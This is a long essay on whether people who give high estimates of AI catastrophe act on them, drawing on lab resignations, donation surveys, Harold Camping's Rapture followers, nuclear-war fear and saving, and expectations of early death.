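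Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 30% if a careful company builds superintelligence first and 40% if a careless one does. A pretraining researcher at the careful company who raises its chance of being first by 0.01 percentage points lowers the overall risk by 0.001 points. But rivals will copy her methods and hurry to keep up, leaving everyone less time for safety work. If that adds 0.002 points to the risk, she does more harm than good and should leave. She and a colleague could both put the overall risk at about 35% and still disagree about whether to resign, because they disagree about how rivals would respond.

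The argument from replacement also implies that if one employee's resignation changes almost nothing, her staying changes almost nothing either, so she can't claim much credit for keeping the company careful. The commenter avoids this problem by claiming that the replacement would be as skilled but less worried about the danger. That could be true, but then worried employees matter only if they eventually act on their worry, which may require personal sacrifice.

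### Pay as an alternative explanation

Critics reply that ordinary self-interest would keep the same people in the same jobs. Marks partly agrees, since he listed commercial incentives as well as the race when he explained why developers continue despite the risk. The incentives are large. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that his vested but locked-up shares were a "huge proportion of my net worth" and that he was stressed about what would happen to them. He suspected that most of his former colleagues didn't dwell on theirs, though money can influence people who don't think about it every day. The work is also fascinating and admired, and researchers who leave the industry will find few other places with enough computing power to do it.

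paddo argues that Amodei's agreement with Coxon cost him nothing and that their real dispute was over who gets to control the technology. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei admits AI might kill everyone but warns against taking this too seriously or asking for anything too costly. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, suggests that laboratories keep worried researchers because it is good business to be seen to care.

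These criticisms of the claim that people stay in order to protect humanity are fair, but they do much less to show that the stated probabilities are false. The selfish researcher described at the start would keep her job whether she put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 50%, so staying for the money is consistent with sincerely expecting a disaster. Some of the critics' anger makes sense only if people believe the numbers they give. Newport, for example, found the replies from Anthropic's staff more shocking than the resignation. Faking an estimate would be a cynical sales pitch, but people who believe their estimates are knowingly taking part in something they think could kill everyone.

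In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter about the danger that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it. Marks signed it and wrote that many staff desperately want to slow down. A slowdown could reduce the value of their shares, so the letter is some evidence that the signers were not acting purely out of self-interest. But signing alongside a thousand others carries little personal risk, and a slowdown that applied to every company might protect the leading companies from new competitors.

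An employee who wanted to prove that she was staying for safety could give away the pay she doesn't need, as Anthropic's founders have pledged to do with most of their wealth. She could also write down in advance what would make her resign, and show it to colleagues who would hold her to it. Hubinger has said publicly that Anthropic isn't clearly on track to align superintelligence. If someone in his position had named a date by which that must change, outsiders could check whether safety was still the reason for staying.

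### Organizing before resigning

Despite his high estimate, Soares advised Coxon, a day or two before Coxon resigned, to consider organizing coworkers at the AI laboratory instead of quitting. He was later glad that Coxon didn't listen. His p(doom) presumably didn't change much in those few weeks, so his advice must have depended on his guess about which course would do more to stop the race.

There was a good case for organizing. A company can replace one researcher but not several hundred at once, and an employee who has left can no longer recruit colleagues at work. Earlier resignations had also drawn less attention. According to paddo, Coxon's first post got 169 million views within a week, while Jan Leike's resignation in 2024 reached about 6 million people and Sharma's about 1 million.

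According to paddo, Coxon's post spread because people still employed at the laboratories confirmed it. If that is right, the resignation was so effective partly because Hubinger and Marks had stayed. Hubinger's estimate would have been less striking from a former employee, since the public had already heard many warnings from people who had quit. But Hubinger and Marks might never have posted if Coxon hadn't resigned. Coxon asked laboratory researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions, which they could do whether they quit or stayed.

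### People with low estimates

Yann LeCun, who founded the AI company AMI Labs, calls any estimate a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. His work is consistent with that view, as Huang's is with his estimate of zero. But Amodei and Musk also run AI companies, and their estimates are 10% or more. If people build AI at almost every level of p(doom), an observer can't infer someone's private estimate from their work on AI.

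It would be surprising and informative if LeCun gave up his company to campaign against superintelligence. But an ordinary researcher with a similarly low estimate could move into AI safety without contradicting herself, because large laboratories pay people to work on it, the problems are interesting, and much of the work also makes products more reliable. Joining Soares's institute in 2014 was therefore better evidence of belief in the risk than joining a safety team at a rich company is now.

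### Surveys of the people who build AI

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who made their decisions public. The large 2023 survey of published AI researchers shows that middle estimates were also common among those who had not spoken publicly. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The typical answer, 5%, had not changed since the previous year's survey. Many researchers thought the risk was substantial and continued to do AI research.

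The survey is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it looks. It included people who work on safety, and most of the others worked on systems they could reasonably think had nothing to do with superintelligence. It also sampled people who had recently published in the field, so it would have missed anyone who had quit years earlier out of fear. The answers are three years old, and both AI and opinion about it have changed a great deal since.

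Newer evidence from inside the companies is less systematic. Marks wrote that the more senior an employee is, the more concerned they tend to be. If he is right, high pay doesn't seem to reduce people's fears, since senior staff have the most money at stake. But some of them founded or joined these companies because they were already worried. The July letter is also inconclusive, because nobody knows how many people read it and declined to sign.

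A survey linking p(doom) to job choice would have to follow people who leave. Researchers could ask staff at several companies for the probability of a defined catastrophe by a given date, then contact them again two years later, wherever they were working. The answers would need to be confidential, because an employee might not want her manager to know that she expects the company's product to cause a catastrophe. Researchers should also ask about pay, since someone with four years of vested shares can more easily afford to resign on principle than a new graduate with student loans.

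### Whether the job or the estimate came first

People who work on AI risk tend to give high estimates. In one forecasting tournament, the 29 AI experts gave much higher probabilities of extinction from AI than the 88 superforecasters, who were generalists with strong records of prediction. The experts may have known more, but some people also choose the field because they are already frightened. The person who sought counseling over a shortened forecast was also moving into AI work, so their career changed more than their savings did.

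Working in AI safety can also raise a person's estimate of the risk. A safety researcher spends her days looking for ways AI could go wrong, alongside colleagues who do the same. Her friendships, reputation and next grant may depend on the danger being real. If she comes to think the risk is 1%, she may be embarrassed to say so, or she may move to another field and drop out of surveys of safety researchers. If employers prefer to hire people who are already worried, that raises the average estimate among safety researchers further. None of this makes a researcher insincere, and she may have been right to change her mind. Hinton became alarmed after decades of work on neural networks, and it would be odd to discount his view because of that experience.

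Departures, by contrast, can lower a laboratory's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The Algorithmic Bridge predicts that worried researchers will all eventually leave. Suppose half the staff of a company of 100 put the probability at 30% and the other half at 2%, for an average of 16%. If 30 of the worried employees resign, the average falls to 10%, although nobody has become more optimistic. An outsider comparing surveys taken before and after the resignations might conclude that working closely with AI makes people less afraid of it.

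Safety fellowships, which train newcomers and often turn away good applicants, offer a way to test whether working in AI safety makes people more worried or worried people choose the work. An organizer could ask every applicant for a p(doom) before making any decisions and again two years later. Applicants who narrowly got in should be like those who narrowly missed in most respects, including how worried they were when they applied. If those who got in later gave clearly higher estimates, the work or the people around them must have raised those estimates. If the two groups still matched, it would be more reasonable to treat a career in AI safety as a result of someone's fears than as a cause of them.

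## Donations

People who keep ordinary jobs can still act on a fear of AI by donating to fund others' work on reducing the risk. Expecting a catastrophe is a reason to save less. It can also be a reason to give more, but only for people who care about others and think their money would help prevent the catastrophe.

Suppose Clara puts the chance of extinction at 5% and thinks each extra $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower it by 0.1 percentage points. By her estimate, giving $10,000 would lower it by one in 100 million, which on average would save 80 of the world's 8 billion people. Giving the same amount to a health charity that saves a life for every $5,000 would save two. David is as generous as Clara and far more frightened. He puts the chance of extinction at 99%, but he doesn't give to AI safety because he thinks nothing can lower that chance.

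Clara has almost no selfish reason to give, because her $10,000 gift lowers her own risk of death by only one in 100 million. If she would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, that reduction is worth ten cents to her. If she gave nothing, a critic couldn't tell whether she doubted the danger, doubted the charities or preferred to keep her money.

### Donors who have stated an estimate

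Vasco Grilo, Colbourn's opponent in the 2024 bet, had given mostly to AI safety but moved towards animal welfare as he became more skeptical about efforts to prevent extinction. He estimates the risk at one in ten million a year, or about one in a million over a decade. If $1 billion removed all of that risk, it would save 8,000 lives on average, at $125,000 each. Unless he also counted future generations, a health charity would be a much better use of his money.

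But his view of AI does not fully explain where the money went. He calculates that spending about $3.40 on campaigns for better treatment of chickens does as much good as saving a human life. Someone who accepts that figure, and counts only people now alive, should fund these campaigns rather than a $1 billion AI safety program unless the program lowers the risk of extinction by at least 3.7 percentage points. A donor who put the entire risk at 3% could therefore have made the same switch as Grilo, even though their estimates of the risk would differ enormously.

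Jeff Kaufman, who wrote the blog post on retirement accounts and short timelines, has become more worried and given a larger share of his income. Kaufman (2026), in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, reports that he and his wife gave away 81% of their 2025 income, about $142,000, partly by taking $72,000 out of savings. He thinks there is about a 10% chance that by 2028 things will have gone so badly that neither he nor his readers are around for a follow-up. Over two years, that is a risk of about 5% a year, nearly five times the annual rate implied by 10% over ten years. He warns readers not to put much weight on his numbers.

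The couple had given half their income since 2014, so his recent alarm can account only for the increase, roughly $55,000. They also gave much less in dollars than in 2022, when he still worked for a large technology company. Not all their giving goes to AI safety. Kaufman's public list of donations includes gifts to political candidates and salary he gave up at SecureBio, a nonprofit where he works on an early warning system for engineered pandemics. He considers this work more urgent because AI can increasingly replace advice from expert virologists.

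In the same year, the couple paid about $52,000 into retirement accounts. Judged by those accounts alone, Kaufman would have seemed not to act on his fears. He now thinks they should stop contributing and donate the money, because he expects savings to improve their lives only if AI turns out not to matter much. He also estimates that if he is wrong, they could still pay off their house, keep about $1 million and live on roughly $100,000 a year before tax, including rent from tenants.

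In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, aaboyles, a real donor who resembles David, had recently come to expect AI to cause an existential catastrophe within years, not decades. But aaboyles thought the projects wealthy donors were funding would probably fail, and saw essentially no room for gifts from people who weren't rich. The post gives no percentage, but aaboyles was clearly alarmed and had a reason not to give to AI safety that was consistent with that alarm.

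The new forecast also made aaboyles reconsider giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, because most of a bed net's benefit comes in the future. Suppose a net saves a child who would live another 60 years if there were no catastrophe. If the chance of extinction is 50% per decade, she can expect only about 14 more years. A donor who believes this and thinks nobody can prevent the catastrophe should prefer gifts that help quickly, such as pain relief or cash for a hungry family. A donor who switched to such gifts would be acting on a high p(doom) without giving anything to AI safety.

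### What donor surveys show

Effective altruism is a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* was the last edition of the movement's regular survey to ask how much people gave. Of 2,056 respondents, 1,423 reported how much they gave in 2019, but only 429 said which kinds of charity they supported. Of those 429, 62% gave to charities that fight global poverty and 18% to charities concerned with AI or the long-term future. They gave about $1.70 million to the poverty charities and about $0.42 million to the AI and long-term charities.

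By 2024, AI ranked at least as high as poverty among effective altruists' stated priorities. Of roughly 1,850 people who rated causes that year, 35% called AI risks a top priority and 30% said the same of global health and poverty. These ratings are only weak evidence that effective altruists prioritize AI but donate to global health, because the donation answers are five years older and the 2024 question asked where resources should go, not where respondents sent their own money.

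Someone who ranks AI first can also reasonably give to another cause if a large foundation already funds the best AI projects. One estimate from around 2021 put the movement's giving at $420 million a year, about 60% of it through Open Philanthropy, which Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskowitz fund. Survey respondents reported giving $10.7 million in total, and 1.3% of donors provided 60% of that. The dollar totals for each cause could therefore shift if a few rich donors changed their minds, even if everyone else's beliefs stayed the same.

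A small donation from someone who worries about AI is poor evidence that the worry is insincere, because even people who choose a career so they can give often donate a small share of their income. Some effective altruists describe their career as "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. In the 2020 survey, the typical person in that group gave 4.58% of their income. Many were new to the movement, and the typical figure was around 20% among those who had joined between 2009 and 2014. Henry, the researcher who built a shelter from a plant-growing tent, is unusual in giving away a third of his income.

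None of these results link individual gifts to a p(doom). In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers working on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, but they were asked how the field should divide its resources, which may differ from how they spend their own. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse 2024* comes closer. It surveyed 4,890 American adults between July and September 2024 about both donations and concerns about AI. Comparing the two sets of answers would show whether people who worry about AI give more. To connect their giving with extinction, researchers would also need to distinguish fear for humanity from worry about jobs.

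### The founders' pledge

Dario Amodei and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. According to Inshorts' *Anthropic's billionaire founders pledge to donate 80% of wealth*, Forbes put each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion in December 2025, well before the company sold shares to the public. At that value, each would give away nearly $3 billion and keep about $740 million, enough to buy almost anything they wanted.

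The pledge is also weak evidence of belief in extinction risk. Amodei said the danger was "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". That is a reason to give money away even if AI never kills anyone, so LeCun could make the same pledge without contradicting his low estimate.

Pledges are also imperfect evidence of donations. Fortune (2026) mentions critics' complaint that most signers of the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to donate most of their wealth, have not yet followed through. Among people in the 2020 survey who had ever pledged to give 10% of their income, fewer than half reported giving that much the year before, though some may have pledged only recently.

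The date of a gift matters more to someone worried about AI catastrophe than to someone worried about inequality, because money that arrives in 2040 cannot pay for safety research in 2027. A founder who gave shares to independent safety researchers now would provide much better evidence of that concern than one who promised a larger sum with no deadline or stated cause.

### How much a belief would require

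In Growiec and Prettner's model of impatience, fear of extinction makes people less willing to pay for prevention, which is an investment in the future. The economists suggest this may help explain why societies neglect extinction risks. They make an exception for people who believe a particular measure, such as pausing the development of dangerous AI, would lower the risk.

A simplified calculation shows why the exception matters. Count each year of human survival as worth 1, and discount later years by 1% a year for ordinary impatience as well as by the annual hazard *h*. The whole future is then worth about

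1/(0.01 + *h*).

That is 67 if the hazard is 0.5% a year and 13 if it is 6.7%. Permanently lowering the hazard by 0.1 percentage points adds 4.8 in the safer world but only 0.17 in the more dangerous one, where something else would probably kill everyone soon. Removing the hazard adds 33 in the safer world and 87 in the more dangerous one. A person who expects extinction within a decade or so may therefore be right to ignore small reductions in the hazard and give generously to a campaign to stop AI. Colbourn supported such a campaign by having Grilo send €10,000 to PauseAI and agreeing to repay Grilo double if the world survived.

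Growiec and Prettner did not test their theoretical argument on donors. Kaufman is one counterexample. In 2024 he thought there was about a 10% chance that AI, war or another major event would make life unrecognizable within two years. In 2026 he put the chance of substantial change by 2028 at about 55%. By then he was giving a larger share of his income, because he thought money could still make a difference.

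In a separate paper, *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) also estimate how much consumption humanity as a whole should give up to remove the risk of extinction from AI. They imagine a benevolent social planner who decides for everyone. In one case, AI takes control of the economy and makes it grow by 30% a year, satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year. The planner would then give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With only a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would still give up at least 10% of consumption under every combination of growth and discounting they tried.

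Giving up 87.5% of consumption sounds like accepting poverty, but at that rate of growth, the remaining eighth would be worth more than today's entire consumption after about seven years. The result also depends on how much better life is now than bare survival. With logarithmic satisfaction, the share the planner would give up is

1 − e^(−*p*(ln *C* + *g*/*ρ*)),

where *p* is the chance of immediate extinction, *C* is today's consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to stay alive, *g* is growth and *ρ* is the discount rate. To get 87.5%, *C* must be about 47,000, which seems far too high. If people consume 50 times the minimum, the share falls to 75%, and if growth is also an ordinary 1.75% a year, it falls to 36%. That is still far more than the world spends on AI safety.

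The planner's attitude to risk matters even more when the alternative is not to build the AI. With logarithmic satisfaction, the planner would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction to get 30% growth. With γ = 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, the limit is 0.28%. Two people who agree that the risk is 10% could therefore disagree about whether to take it.

These figures don't show how much an individual should give, because the planner spends everyone's money and, by assumption, removes the whole risk. A woman who gave up 87.5% of her own income would remove almost none of it, and her neighbors would benefit as much as she did without paying. If she cares only about herself, she should donate nothing but vote for a tax that makes everyone contribute. A critic could fairly ask whether she supports such a tax. If she cares about strangers, how much she should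 give depends on how much she owes them, and people disagree about that even when nobody doubts the danger, as with malaria.

### Giving now or later

Michael Dickens put a large sum from a job at a technology startup into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that he can distribute over many years. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) assumes that his money will stop mattering after the singularity, when AI transforms the world. He wants to give equal amounts each year until then, because early gifts have longer to produce results but later gifts benefit from better information.

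If he knew the singularity would come in five years, he would give 20% of the original fund each year, and if he knew it would come in ten, he would give 10%. If he thought the two dates equally likely, he would assign half the fund to each plan, giving 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year for another five. For a wider range of dates with a median of seven years, the best plan under his model is to give about 20% at first and less each year after that. The calculation is the same whether he expects the singularity to be wonderful or fatal, so readers can infer his timeline from his pace of giving, but not his p(doom).

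Dickens's model leaves out investment returns, and a reader objected that funds specializing in AI had been growing extremely fast. Dickens replied that strong past returns do not justify expecting strong future ones, and that adding his usual assumption of 5% a year would change the results little. MacAskill goes further than the reader and advises large donors to invest now and give most of their money during the period when AI is improving fastest. In a draft, he suggested that a large donor might give away only 5% of their current charitable budget before the end of 2029.

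Critics of his advice propose 30% to 50%. They point out that future donors already own shares in AI companies, so everyone's charitable funds would grow together. In their example, $1 billion might be half of all giving in a field today. If it grew tenfold while newly rich donors began giving $1 trillion a year, it would be 1% of the total. They also argue that new organizations need years to learn how to use money well. Mowshowitz objects that by the time a donor is ready to give, everyone may be dead or the important decisions may already have been made.

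A short timeline therefore favors giving quickly only if the donor expects money to lose its influence once powerful AI arrives. To test whether donors act on that expectation, researchers could ask holders of donor-advised funds when they expect powerful AI and whether their gifts would still matter afterwards. They could then check what share of each fund is paid out every year. Among donors who expect their gifts to stop mattering, those with five-year timelines should give much faster than those with twenty-year timelines, even if they support animal shelters or malaria clinics. Following the same donors as their forecasts changed would be an even better test, because a generous person with a long timeline may always give faster than a cautious person with a short one. Kaufman expects that by 2028 he will have given away all his remaining savings outside his retirement accounts.

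## How belief and action match for other feared disasters

Critics who are suspicious of AI pessimists with pensions assume that people who sincerely expect a catastrophe usually change what they do with their money. Researchers have tested that assumption on people who feared divine judgment, nuclear war or an early death. The Millerites' businesses are weak evidence of what they believed, because nobody measured their faith separately from their business decisions. In 2011, four economists measured belief and financial choices separately in a similar group.

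### A prophecy with a date

Harold Camping, a California radio host, taught that the Rapture would come on May 21, 2011. God would take the saved to heaven, everyone else would endure five months of chaos, and God would destroy creation on October 21. Camping's network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars publicizing the date. His followers expected money to be useless to them after May 21, whether they went to heaven or stayed behind. *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) used that expectation to measure how strongly his followers believed him.

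On the two Sundays before the last weekend, the economists set up a table outside Camping's Bible study and recruited people as they left. They did the same outside a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ to return soon, but believe nobody can know the date.

Each volunteer chose privately between a $5 check that day and a larger check that they could cash four weeks later, after the predicted Rapture. A sheet showed 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500. Volunteers circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day, and the smallest amount they circled was their cutoff. Those who preferred the $5 to every amount circled a box instead. The economists then tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew a ball. A volunteer who had circled its amount got a postdated check for that sum, and anyone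 else got the $5.

Under this procedure, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, people do best by reporting the lowest amount they would actually wait for, because their answers don't affect the number on the ball. Suppose a woman would wait for $20 but not for less. If she circles only amounts of $50 or more and the ball shows $30, she gets $5 when she would have preferred to wait for the $30. If she circles $10 and the ball shows $10, she has to wait for a sum she didn't think was worth waiting for.

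The economists left out two visitors who weren't members of the group and a mother and daughter who had discussed the experiment. Of the remaining 23 followers of Camping, 22 had a cutoff of $500 or more, and the other chose $200. Among the 29 Adventists, the median cutoff was $7 and the average was about $20.

To turn a cutoff into a belief, let δ be what a dollar in four weeks is worth today to someone who is sure the world will continue, and let *p* be the chance that it does continue. A person whose cutoff is *V* dollars is indifferent between the two payments, so

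5 = *δpV*.

The Adventists' median gives δ = 5/7, or about 0.71. If Camping's followers were equally patient, a cutoff of $500 implies that *p* = 5/(0.71 × 500), or about 1.4%, so they put the chance of the Rapture at 98.6% or more. Their estimates could have been higher, because research ethics rules prevented the economists from offering larger sums, and some followers might have turned down $5,000 too. By the same calculation, the person who chose $200 put the chance at about 96.5%. These choices were consistent with the unpaid part of the survey, in which the vast majority of followers had said they were certain.

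Augenblick and colleagues also varied how much money followers could expect to lose by acting on their belief. For half the volunteers, the choices would count if one coin came up heads, and for the rest only if four coins all did, a 6% chance. Someone who accepted every amount above $5 would receive $79 on average if the choice counted. If the world survived, refusing therefore cost a follower about $37 on average in the first condition and less than $5 in the second. The economists suspected that some people choose to believe because they think belief earns salvation, as in Pascal's wager, and that the least convinced would stop if believing cost them more money. The followers refused the later money just as firmly in both conditions, though with so few people the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

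### Why the Camping test is stronger than a public bet

Colbourn valued the publicity from his survival bets, whereas Camping's followers made their choices where their neighbors couldn't see them. The followers also owed nothing afterwards, so one who took the $5 couldn't have been planning to default. The payment date fell after a deadline they all accepted, so nobody could refuse on the grounds that the end might come slightly later.

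The Adventists' choices help rule out other explanations. If the volunteers had misunderstood the procedure, distrusted postdated checks or badly needed cash, many Adventists should have turned down the larger sums too. Camping's followers may have trusted academics less than the Adventists did, but that distrust could explain the followers' choices without any belief in the Rapture only if they saw less than a 2% chance that the check was good.

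The sample has other weaknesses. About half the people who read the consent form declined to take part. Some people in both groups objected that the experiment resembled gambling or work on the Sabbath, and they were probably stricter believers than those who stayed. On the other hand, people who attend a preacher's Bible study a week or two before the predicted end of the world are probably more committed than most of his radio audience. The experiment therefore shows that some of Camping's listeners sincerely believed his prediction, but not what share of them did.

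Religious people may also think God is watching even when they choose in private. A follower who believed that salvation required complete faith had a reason to refuse the later money even if she had doubts. Van Leeuwen, who argues that religious credence guides people mainly in sacred settings, could add that she made her choice just outside a Bible study. But several followers told the economists they were also spending their savings or making similar decisions, which suggests the belief influenced them outside religious settings.

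After May 21 the economists studied an online forum where believers discussed the prophecy. Two hours after the Rapture was due to begin, the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that it would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, somebody pointed out that the essay had ignored daylight saving time. On May 23 Camping announced that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place. Yudkowsky's man who claims to have a dragon in his garage makes similar excuses, but he knows in advance that visitors will find nothing. If the people on the forum were like those in the experiment, they really expected the Rapture and made excuses only after it failed to come. A person who explains away a failed forecast may therefore have sincerely believed it.

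On average, the Adventists put about a 40% chance on Judgment Day coming within their lifetimes, which would be a middle estimate for AI catastrophe. Spread evenly over 40 years, that is about 1.3% a year, or 0.1% over four weeks. A risk that small should raise a $7 cutoff by less than a cent, so an Adventist who sincerely expected the end at some point would choose almost exactly as an atheist would.

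### Fear of nuclear war and saving

Nuclear war is in some ways a closer parallel to AI, because people disagreed about how likely it was and nobody could give a date. The economist Joel Slemrod suspected that Americans saved less when they feared it more, and he tested this in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982). He measured the danger by the Doomsday Clock, which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* move closer to midnight when they think nuclear conflict has become more likely. He found a large effect on private saving but did not consider his tests conclusive. The clock also reflects the editors' view of the danger rather than savers' own.

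Six years later, Slemrod used Gallup polls that had asked people in many countries to rate the chance of a world war within ten years on a scale from 0 to 10. In 1986, 49% of Americans put it at 50% or more, compared with 15% of people in Japan, where saving was exceptionally high. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1988) compared twenty rich countries in the early 1980s, allowing for income growth, the age of the population, public pensions and how many older men still worked. Where the share of people who thought war likely was 10 percentage points higher, the net private saving rate was 4.1 points lower. The published version (Slemrod, 1990) covers nineteen countries and reports the same figure.

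An effect that large is hard to believe. If the additional 10% of people were the only ones who changed their behavior, each would have to cut their saving by about 41% of their income, which is far more than most people save. The two-period model implies that someone whose chance of survival falls from 100% to 50% should cut saving by a third. If that 10% had been saving 15% of their income, such a cut would lower the national saving rate by about half a percentage point, an eighth of Slemrod's estimate.

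His result also depends on giving large countries more weight. When he counted all countries equally, the estimate fell to about 2.2 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. "World war" may have meant a nuclear exchange to Americans but something milder to speakers of other languages. And with so few countries, an unmeasured difference between them, such as a national habit of thrift, could explain much of the pattern.

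Comparing people within one country avoids some of these problems. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be adding to their savings and more likely to be drawing them down. They also tended to report less favorable changes in their saving and more modest plans for it. The relationship remained after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics, so general gloominess is unlikely to explain all of it. But a survey can't easily show whether the fear or the low saving came first. Money trouble can make people pessimistic about the future in general, and it may also explain why some American workers who fear losing their jobs to AI expect to save less.

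Changes over time give mixed support to the idea that fear of nuclear war reduces saving. Russett (1994), in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, found that this fear lowered American saving during much of the period from 1948 to 1993. However, Russett and Slemrod report that the share of Americans who saw at least a 50% chance of world war within ten years fell from 52% in 1983 to 29% in 1989. By Slemrod's international estimate, that drop should have raised the saving rate by about nine percentage points, but Americans saved less at the end of the 1980s than at the beginning. Fear of nuclear war probably reduced saving somewhat, but its effect must have been small enough for other economic changes to outweigh it.

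Fear of a war that people expect to survive can have the opposite effect. In *The Impact of Geopolitical Risk on Consumer Expectations and Spending*, Gorodnichenko, Georgarakos and colleagues (2025) surveyed households in the euro area about the conflicts then under way. They randomly told some people to imagine that the wars would end within months and others that they might last for years (University of Texas, *when foreign wars abroad hit wallets at home*, 2025). People who imagined longer wars expected higher prices, higher taxes and slower growth, and said they would spend less. Random assignment shows that the imagined length of the wars caused these differences, but the households were describing hypothetical rather than actual spending.

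These households expected to be poorer, whereas many Americans in the 1980s expected a nuclear war to kill them. Fear of becoming poor and fear of dying have opposite effects on saving, which could cancel out in a survey that doesn't distinguish them and make it seem that fear has no effect. A trial registered by Gründler and Wochner (2025), *War risk and household financial decisions*, could provide better evidence. They plan to tell households in Germany how likely experts think a war there is, then measure how this affects saving and investment. The trial runs until January 2027.

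### Why most people did nothing about nuclear war

The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986) and found much less sign of fear in how Americans behaved. The average person in a Pittsburgh survey saw a one-third chance of nuclear war within their lifetime, and in Chicago the figure was one-half. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor. From these answers, Fiske calculated that people were in effect giving themselves about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. Yet they seldom worried about it. Although 77% favored a freeze on nuclear weapons by both sides, most took no action, such as writing to politicians, signing petitions or giving money to campaigns.

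Slemrod and Fiske can both be right because they looked at different kinds of action. A woman who expects to die young benefits from spending her savings whatever anyone else does, but writing to her senator takes an evening and almost certainly won't prevent a war. Fiske defended the average citizen on these grounds, arguing that inaction isn't irrational for someone who thinks, perhaps correctly, that protest makes no difference. The studies she reviewed covered political activity and preparations for survival, not saving, so the same people could have been saving less.

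The few people who did act disagreed about what action could achieve. Antinuclear activists thought that citizens could prevent a nuclear war but that nobody would survive one. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought people could survive a war but not prevent it. Some studies found that activists thought war was more likely than other people did, but other studies did not find this. Soares and Henry differ similarly, as Soares campaigns to stop a catastrophe and Henry built a tent to survive one.

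One survey in Fiske's review also identified a group of "hedonists", who thought the prospect of nuclear war justified enjoying themselves immediately. They considered war quite likely but reported only moderate worry. Aella and Kokotajlo, who are spending their savings, may be in a similar frame of mind. A person's calm is therefore weak evidence that they don't expect a catastrophe.

How much people thought about nuclear war also mattered to whether they acted. Activists reported thinking about it for several minutes a day, while most people hardly thought about it at all. In November 1983 an enormous American audience watched *The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack. For a few weeks, both viewers and non-viewers thought about nuclear war more often. Some people phoned antinuclear groups for information, but the White House and Congress didn't receive large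 numbers of letters, and support for disarmament didn't change.

A real attack may have a stronger effect. University of Michigan's *How America Responds (Part 1)* reports on interviews with 668 American households in the weeks after September 11, 2001. The researchers were surprised by how closely people's sense of personal safety was connected to their investment choices. But the danger was still fresh in people's minds, and fear that fades within weeks will have little effect on a 30-year pension.

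### Expecting to die early

Fiske begins her review with a friend who has cancer and a one-third chance of dying from it. The friend seldom worries, doesn't seek support and carries on with her normal life. Fiske uses the story as an analogy for the average American. In the two-period model, someone with a two-thirds chance of survival should save 40% of her wealth instead of 50%. The friend could make exactly that change and still appear to an observer to be living as before.

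A terminal diagnosis is a stronger test because the patient has much less doubt about the outcome and a rough idea of the date. But illness can also affect a patient's choices by ending a salary, bringing large medical bills or making travel impossible, and a dying parent may spend less to leave more to the children. In the late 1980s and 1990s, some Americans dying of AIDS sold their life insurance policies to investors for cash. The sale alone didn't show whether the seller wanted a last holiday or needed to pay for treatment.

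Most of these complications don't apply to people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, because they are still healthy when they find out. Chow and colleagues reported that these carriers are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. That is a large response, and because the test result is private, few of them can have been trying to impress anyone. A degree takes years to pay off and carriers know they will probably become ill in middle age, so they have an unusually strong reason to act on what they believe.

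Most people have only a vague idea of how long they will live, but it may also affect how much they save. *YOLO* (Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, 2019) compared Americans' expectations with official death rates and found that young people were too pessimistic and old people too optimistic. In an early version of the study, 28-year-old men put their chance of surviving another five years at 92.8%, when it was really 99.4%. The gap is equivalent to an extra risk of death of about 1.4% a year, the same as a 13% chance of extinction within ten years would add. In the economists' model of lifetime saving, young people with such beliefs saved 26% less than they would with accurate expectations. Most people save only a small part of their income, so a modest increase in spending can reduce their saving by that much.

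The 26% comes from a model, but the survey answers are consistent with it. Among nearly 5,000 respondents, Heimer and colleagues found that those with larger errors in their expectations were more likely not to save at all or to rely on credit cards. The link held after the economists controlled for income and education, and it was at least as strong as the link between saving and financial literacy. They couldn't ethically manipulate people's beliefs about death to test directly whether the errors caused the behavior. Showing half the respondents the official figures made little difference to the expectations they reported.

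Other answers in the survey were too extreme to take literally. The average 38-year-old man underestimated his chance of living one more year by more than 10 percentage points. A 10% risk of death every year would give him about a 65% chance of dying within ten years, and few men who expected that would bother with a pension. He answered by moving a slider between 0 and 100, and a man who feels almost sure he will survive may stop at 88. He could then behave as if the risk were 1% without having lied. A p(doom) of 10% may be an equally rough attempt to put a feeling into numbers.

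### Investors who barely follow their own forecasts

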